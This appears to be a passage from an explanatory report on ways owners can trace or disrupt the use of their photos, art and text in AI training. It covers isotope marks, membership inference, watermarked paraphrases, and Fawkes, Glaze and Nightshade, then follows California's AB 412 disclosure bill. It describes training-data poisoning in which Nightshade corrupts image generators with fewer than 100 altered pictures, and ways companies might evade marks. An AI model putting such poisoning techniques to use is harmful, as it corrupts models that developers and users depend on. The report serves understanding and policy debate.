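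Zhang and colleagues showed that drawing the mark at random and ranking it against a reserved list would fix the problem. Their bound also explains why the original test does so badly. The test compares the published mark with only one unused mark, so a classifier that was not trained on the marked images could still rank the published mark first up to half the time. The t-test lowers this rate somewhat by discarding cases where the difference between the two marks is too small.

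Using 100 marks would lower that limit to 1%, but testing each on 250 photos would take 25,000 queries, ten times as many as before. Taylor could keep using ImageNet pictures as marks. The detection rate might be lower, since a published mark would have to beat 99 others instead of one, and the isotope experiments don't show how often that would happen.

Chen and Pattabiraman also describe a method by Huang and colleagues that makes two altered copies of the data, publishes one at random, and checks which copy the model treats more like training data. But the method was designed for people who can mark 1% to 10% of a dataset, and it did considerably worse when they tried it with much smaller shares.

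Bouaziz and colleagues developed a test that lets the owner of a whole labelled dataset calculate the exact odds of a chance match. The owner generates secret images of random noise, gives each a random label, and subtly alters about 0.1% of the dataset so that a classifier trained on it will give the noise images those labels. A classifier with 1,000 labels that never saw the dataset has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each one. With ten secret images, its chance of two or more matches is about 1 in 22,000. Taylor can't use this method, because preparing the changes requires training a model and knowing the labels.

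### How a company could avoid detection

A company might try to find the marked photos and delete them before training. Wenger and colleagues tried several filters on CIFAR-100, including two designed to find backdoors, and none worked well. The better of the two backdoor filters found 32% of the marked images, but it also flagged 36% of the ordinary ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged images were marked, so the company would have to discard more than a third of its dataset or check the flagged images by hand.

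Adding random noise to the training images or to the classifier's outputs didn't help the company either, because the classifier's accuracy fell before the detection rate did. Further training on unrelated images had the same drawback. Routine cropping, flipping and rotating of photos during training, which the team included in all its experiments, made little difference.

The company could also stop publishing probabilities and return only a ranked list of the most likely labels. The test still worked when it compared the label's rank instead of its probability, but it became much worse at telling different people's marks apart. Taylor wouldn't need to do that, but a third party sorting out competing claims would.

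The most effective countermeasure in the paper was for the company to blend a random picture into every training image, so that Taylor's teapot no longer stands out in the training data. When the added pictures had a visibility of 0.2, the detection rate fell to zero. Accuracy also dropped by at least 5%, which the team thought might be unacceptable to some companies. But a company facing expensive lawsuits might well accept that loss, and it wouldn't need to know who had marked their photos.

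Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, later defeated 11 tracing methods, including isotopes and radioactive data, with only a small loss of accuracy. Isotopes had at first faced mostly weak opposition, which is common. *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of ways to protect images by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), found that researchers still test most of these methods mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

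A company might also remove the mark unintentionally. Companies regularly train many commercial models on new data, and Wenger and colleagues warned that a classifier might gradually stop responding to the teapot if the company kept adding ordinary photos of Taylor. They had not tested this, nor had they tested classifiers with millions of labels, which a facial recognition company might need.

Many such companies don't use a classifier of this kind. Commercial services usually compare a new photo with a database of stored photos and return the closest matches. Wenger and colleagues therefore ran a different test on Amazon's Rekognition. They stored 100 photos of each of 100 people and marked some of the photos of ten of them. Searching with new photos that had the same mark returned a marked photo from the database 80% of the time. Searching with an exact copy of a stored photo returned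 the original as the top match, so Taylor would hardly need a mark to find a selfie there. Finding it would show that the company had stored the selfie, but not that anyone had trained a model on it.

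## Protecting work from image generators, and asking what they were trained on

The isotope test requires label probabilities, but an image generator such as Stable Diffusion returns only a picture. An illustrator who suspects a company trained a generator on their drawings can prompt it for a picture in their style. Even a close imitation would not prove the suspicion, because the generator could have learned the style from fan art.

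Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Its predictions tend to be slightly better on pictures from its training set, which makes a form of membership inference possible. In *CDI* (2025), Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues found this signal too weak to identify single pictures in large models, so they combined measurements across an owner's whole collection and compared them with measurements on pictures the owner had never published. An owner with as few as 70 pictures could tell with more than 99% confidence whether a model had trained on the collection.

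That confidence depends on the unpublished pictures being just like the published ones. Artists often hold work back because it is unfinished or not very good, so Zhang and colleagues' objection to poorly matched comparisons applies here too. Someone also has to feed noisy pictures into the network and read its predictions, which isn't possible if the company offers only a prompt box.

In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) propose a test for text that is closer to the random draw described earlier. The owner has a language model write several paraphrases of a document, each with a statistical watermark made from a different secret key. The owner publishes one paraphrase, keeps the rest private, and later checks whether the suspect model finds the published wording more probable than the private ones. The method detected training on four sets of test questions that appeared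 only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. The owner needs access to the model's word probabilities and must be willing to publish a paraphrase, which may suit an exam writer better than a novelist.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade build on Fawkes, an earlier SAND Lab program for protecting selfies that Shan, Wenger and colleagues described in *Fawkes* (2020). A face recognition network reduces each photo to a list of numbers called features, and treats photos with similar features as photos of the same person. Fawkes makes small changes to the pixels of a user's selfies that move their features towards someone else's. If a company trains its recognition system on the altered selfies, the system associates the user with the wrong features and fails to recognise an ordinary photo of them. This worked at least 95% of the time in the team's tests.

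Glaze applies the same idea to artistic style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) designed it against people who fine-tune an image generator on one artist's work and then produce new pictures in that artist's style. Suppose the illustrator draws realistic portraits in charcoal. Glaze picks a very different style, such as Van Gogh's, and uses an existing program to redraw a portrait in it. The redrawn version serves only as a guide. Glaze then searches for small changes to the original portrait that bring its features close to those of the guide:

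$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{with visible change} \leq p$$

Here $x$ is the portrait, $\delta$ is the set of pixel changes, $\Omega(x,T)$ is the portrait redrawn in style $T$, $\Phi$ is the network that extracts features, and $p$ limits how visible those changes can be. The posted picture still looks like charcoal to a person, but a generator fine-tuned on it learns a style closer to Van Gogh's.

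The team surveyed more than 1,000 artists while developing and testing Glaze. With $p$ set to 0.05, a low level of visible change, Glaze succeeded more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% when the mimic tried countermeasures.

Nightshade is meant for a different opponent: a developer who collects pictures from the whole web to train a general-purpose generator. In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues alter a picture of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat, and leave the caption as "dog". A generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. An attacker doesn't need many, because even a training set of hundreds of millions of pictures contains comparatively few for any one concept. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL. The damage also spread to related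 concepts, and attacks on many concepts at once made the model worse at drawing in general.

According to the team's website, the aim is to make training on unlicensed pictures costly enough that licensing becomes a reasonable alternative, not to break models. Other researchers have since shown that a determined developer can remove much of the protection both programs give. The team replies that it never presented Glaze as a permanent solution.

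Isotopes, Glaze and Nightshade all require the owner to alter pictures before posting them, and all rely on networks learning from a small number of examples. An isotope is meant to give the owner some evidence later that a model was trained on the pictures, without making the model less useful. Nightshade is meant to damage the model and gives the owner no evidence, since nobody can tell whose picture caused a generator to draw a strange dog. The artist also succeeds if the company notices the altered pictures and discards them, but will probably never find out.

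In 2022, before Glaze existed, Wenger and colleagues called detection complementary to making data unusable, citing Fawkes. Extending their remark to Glaze and Nightshade is therefore an inference, but it seems fair because both use the same basic technique as Fawkes.

### Zhao's testimony for AB 412

Zhao has also supported a way to find out about training data without testing the model. On 8 June 2026, he testified to a California Senate committee in favour of AB 412, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have required developers of generative models to tell copyright owners, on request, whether they had used the owners' work.

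In CalMatters' transcript *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), Zhao said that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 13 million times. He said the tools protect only visual artists, not authors, voice actors, musicians or video creators, and only against very specific kinds of misuse. He added that AI companies and research groups constantly attack the tools.

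Two weeks later, Adam Eisgrau of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress argued against the bill, saying that tools such as Nightshade and Glaze made it "increasingly unnecessary", according to *standing strong* (2026), a supporter's account of the second Senate hearing. Zhao's testimony had already answered this. A novelist can't use either program, and an artist who can use them still doesn't learn what a company did with pictures it collected years ago.

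Most of Zhao's testimony was about whether developers could comply. He said that the technology for finding duplicate or very similar files is well known and that Dell, NetApp and HP sell products that do it. He also said he had given the committee a handout with a working implementation. He dated the original algorithm to 1993 and his first paper on the subject to 2003, when he was a graduate student. He said about two dozen other papers had followed the original, including one Sergey Brin wrote before co-founding Google.

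Without such a law, the authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, one of the cases in which Zhao is an expert, had to sue to establish what the company had done. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. The judge ruled that training on books was fair use, a lawful use without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, expected to pay about $3,000 for each work. AB 412 would have required Anthropic to tell those authors that it had used their books, but not to disclose where it got the copies, on which the settlement depended.

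### How near-duplicate matching works

An ordinary hash of a file changes completely if one pixel or letter changes, so it can find only exact copies. Near-duplicate matching uses fingerprints that stay similar after small changes to the file.

For text, a program can hash every overlapping run of five words. A 1,000-word article has 996 such runs. Changing one word in the middle changes five of them, and the other 991 still match, so the program can tell that the two versions are nearly the same. For longer works, it can save space by keeping only the hashes that end in eight binary zeros, about one in 256. It would keep roughly 390 hashes for a 100,000-word novel, and the same 390 for an identical copy, because the choice depends only on the words.

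A simple way to fingerprint a picture is to shrink it to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then record whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour to the right. That gives eight comparisons in each of eight rows, or 64 bits. Resizing the picture or saving it in another format changes few of those bits, so the program reports a match when few bits differ between two pictures. Heavy cropping changes many more, and usually calls for fingerprints based on a neural network's features.

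The developer compares the illustrator's picture with the pictures it collected, without using the trained model. Matching therefore avoids the difficulty of inferring what a model was trained on from its behaviour, which isotopes and membership inference both face. It also works on pictures that the artist posted long ago without any mark. At the hearing, Senator Jerry McNerney drew the same distinction between asking a model where something came from and asking its developer what went into it.

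It also depends on the developer's records and honesty. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), called for a good-faith search of the training datasets and other records that the developer maintains, but didn't require the developer to keep those datasets. A company that had deleted them could search its remaining records, find nothing, and truthfully report that. An artist would have had no independent way to check the answer, except perhaps with a mark planted in advance.

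A match could also wrongly suggest that a model was trained on a file. Industry groups pointed out that developers clean their data and set some of it aside, so a file in a dataset may never be used for training. Anthropic, for example, kept some of its books without training on them. The groups also argued that data prepared for training no longer matches the owner's file. This argument is weaker, because developers can fingerprint data before they convert it, and can usually turn tokens, the word fragments that language models read, back into text.

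### The case against the bill

At the June hearing, Eisgrau objected that a fingerprint would have to identify one work uniquely and also tolerate changes to it. He said these goals conflict, so false positives and false negatives are unavoidable.

The 64-bit picture fingerprint shows the problem. Suppose that unrelated pictures had completely random fingerprints, and that the program reported a match whenever ten or fewer bits differed. The chance that two unrelated pictures match would be

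$$\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{64}{i} \approx \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

At that rate, a search through five billion pictures would return about 50 false matches for every picture an artist asked about. Allowing only five bits to differ would cut this to about one false match in every 450 searches, but the program would then miss more altered copies. These estimates treat pictures as random, but many real ones share a bright sky over dark ground, so actual error rates would be higher.

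A developer can reduce these errors to a manageable level, but not eliminate them, by using longer fingerprints and then comparing the few candidates directly with a small copy of the artist's picture. Zhao's examples from the storage industry don't settle the matter, because finding duplicate files on a hard drive is easier than recognising a cropped picture. The research papers he mentioned are more relevant. Neither side gave the committee an error rate.

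Bauer-Kahan said that at a joint hearing at Stanford in December 2025, a nonprofit searched public datasets for pictures of the legislators and other copyrighted images, and got a yes or no almost instantly. The hearing's agenda, in the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), lists Zhao among the speakers. The demonstration suggests that speed isn't a serious obstacle for images, but a company's private files may not be organised for outsiders to search, as public datasets already are.

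Eisgrau's second objection was that text, images, audio, video and software code all need different techniques, and no single system works reliably across them. A large company can build several systems, but a small one would have to buy or adapt them. Chudi Iregbulem, who runs a music app with a team of three, told the committee that startups like his couldn't afford to comply. He described his app as recommending music and connecting fans, so it might not have counted as a generative model under the bill, though other small developers' products would have.

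The third objection, ownership, was the strongest against the May version of the bill, which required developers to document the registered works in their training data and identify the owners. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, called this impossible. The US Copyright Office has no way to search its records automatically in bulk, and people often register photos in groups with little information about each one. A site like Flickr may mix registered and unregistered pictures. An industry coalition, quoted in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), added that records from before 1978 are scattered and that a registration doesn't necessarily name the current owner.

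Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments at the June hearing that addressed most of this. Developers would no longer have to catalogue anything and would only have to look for works whose owners had provided proof of identity and registration numbers.

| | Text of 28 May 2026 | Text of 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cataloguing | Document registered works used in training and make reasonable efforts to identify their owners | None |
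| Fingerprints | Publish what owners need to make compatible fingerprints | Use fingerprints or an equivalent method where appropriate |
| Answering an owner | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Penalty | $1,000 per violation or actual damages, with each late day a separate violation | The same, but only after 30 days' notice and a chance to put things right |

Part of the ownership problem remained, because the final text required proof of the applicant's identity but didn't say how a developer should check that the applicant still owned the work. The penalties also worried the coalition. A developer who answered a single owner 90 days late could owe $90,000 without any proof of harm, although a developer who responded within 30 days of the notice would owe nothing.

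BSA (2026), a software industry group, also objected that California shouldn't penalise developers for failing to answer questions about a use that federal judges had found lawful. EFF and others added that federal copyright law overrides state laws of this kind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought federal law probably didn't override the bill, because it gave copyright owners no power to stop training or charge for it, but they couldn't rule out a conflict with the wider purposes of federal law. They also noted that the fair-use rulings depended heavily on the facts of each case. To win a claim over a similar-looking picture, an unknown artist usually has to show that the company had access to the original. Without a law like AB 412, getting that evidence may require an expensive lawsuit.

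OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, asked legislators at the Stanford hearing not to require such disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, Gray questioned whether training data was the right place to intervene and suggested labour protections and industrial policy as other ways to help creative workers.

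The bill, had it passed, would have covered only some of the people in these disputes. It applied only to works registered with the Copyright Office or, for old sound recordings, protected by a separate law, so an illustrator who had never registered a drawing couldn't have used it. It exempted models trained only on free public datasets, which artists can in principle search for themselves. It wouldn't have helped Taylor either, because a face classifier isn't a generative model.

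### What happened to the bill

The bill had passed the Assembly 45 to 16 in May 2025. The first Senate committee approved it 6 to 2 after Zhao testified, and the Judiciary Committee added the notice period and approved it 12 to 0 on 23 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. On 3 August the Appropriations Committee moved it to the suspense file, a group of bills with significant costs to the state that the committee decides on together.

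On 13 August the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on its suspense file. Its published list, *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026), gives no reason. Committees in the two houses held about a quarter of the 854 bills on their suspense files that month. CSAC, an association of California counties, explained in its *Legislative Update* that this was the last chance for bills to leave those committees before the session ended, so the bills that were held were "effectively dead". CalMatters' *AB 412* page showed no further action as of late November 2026, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.
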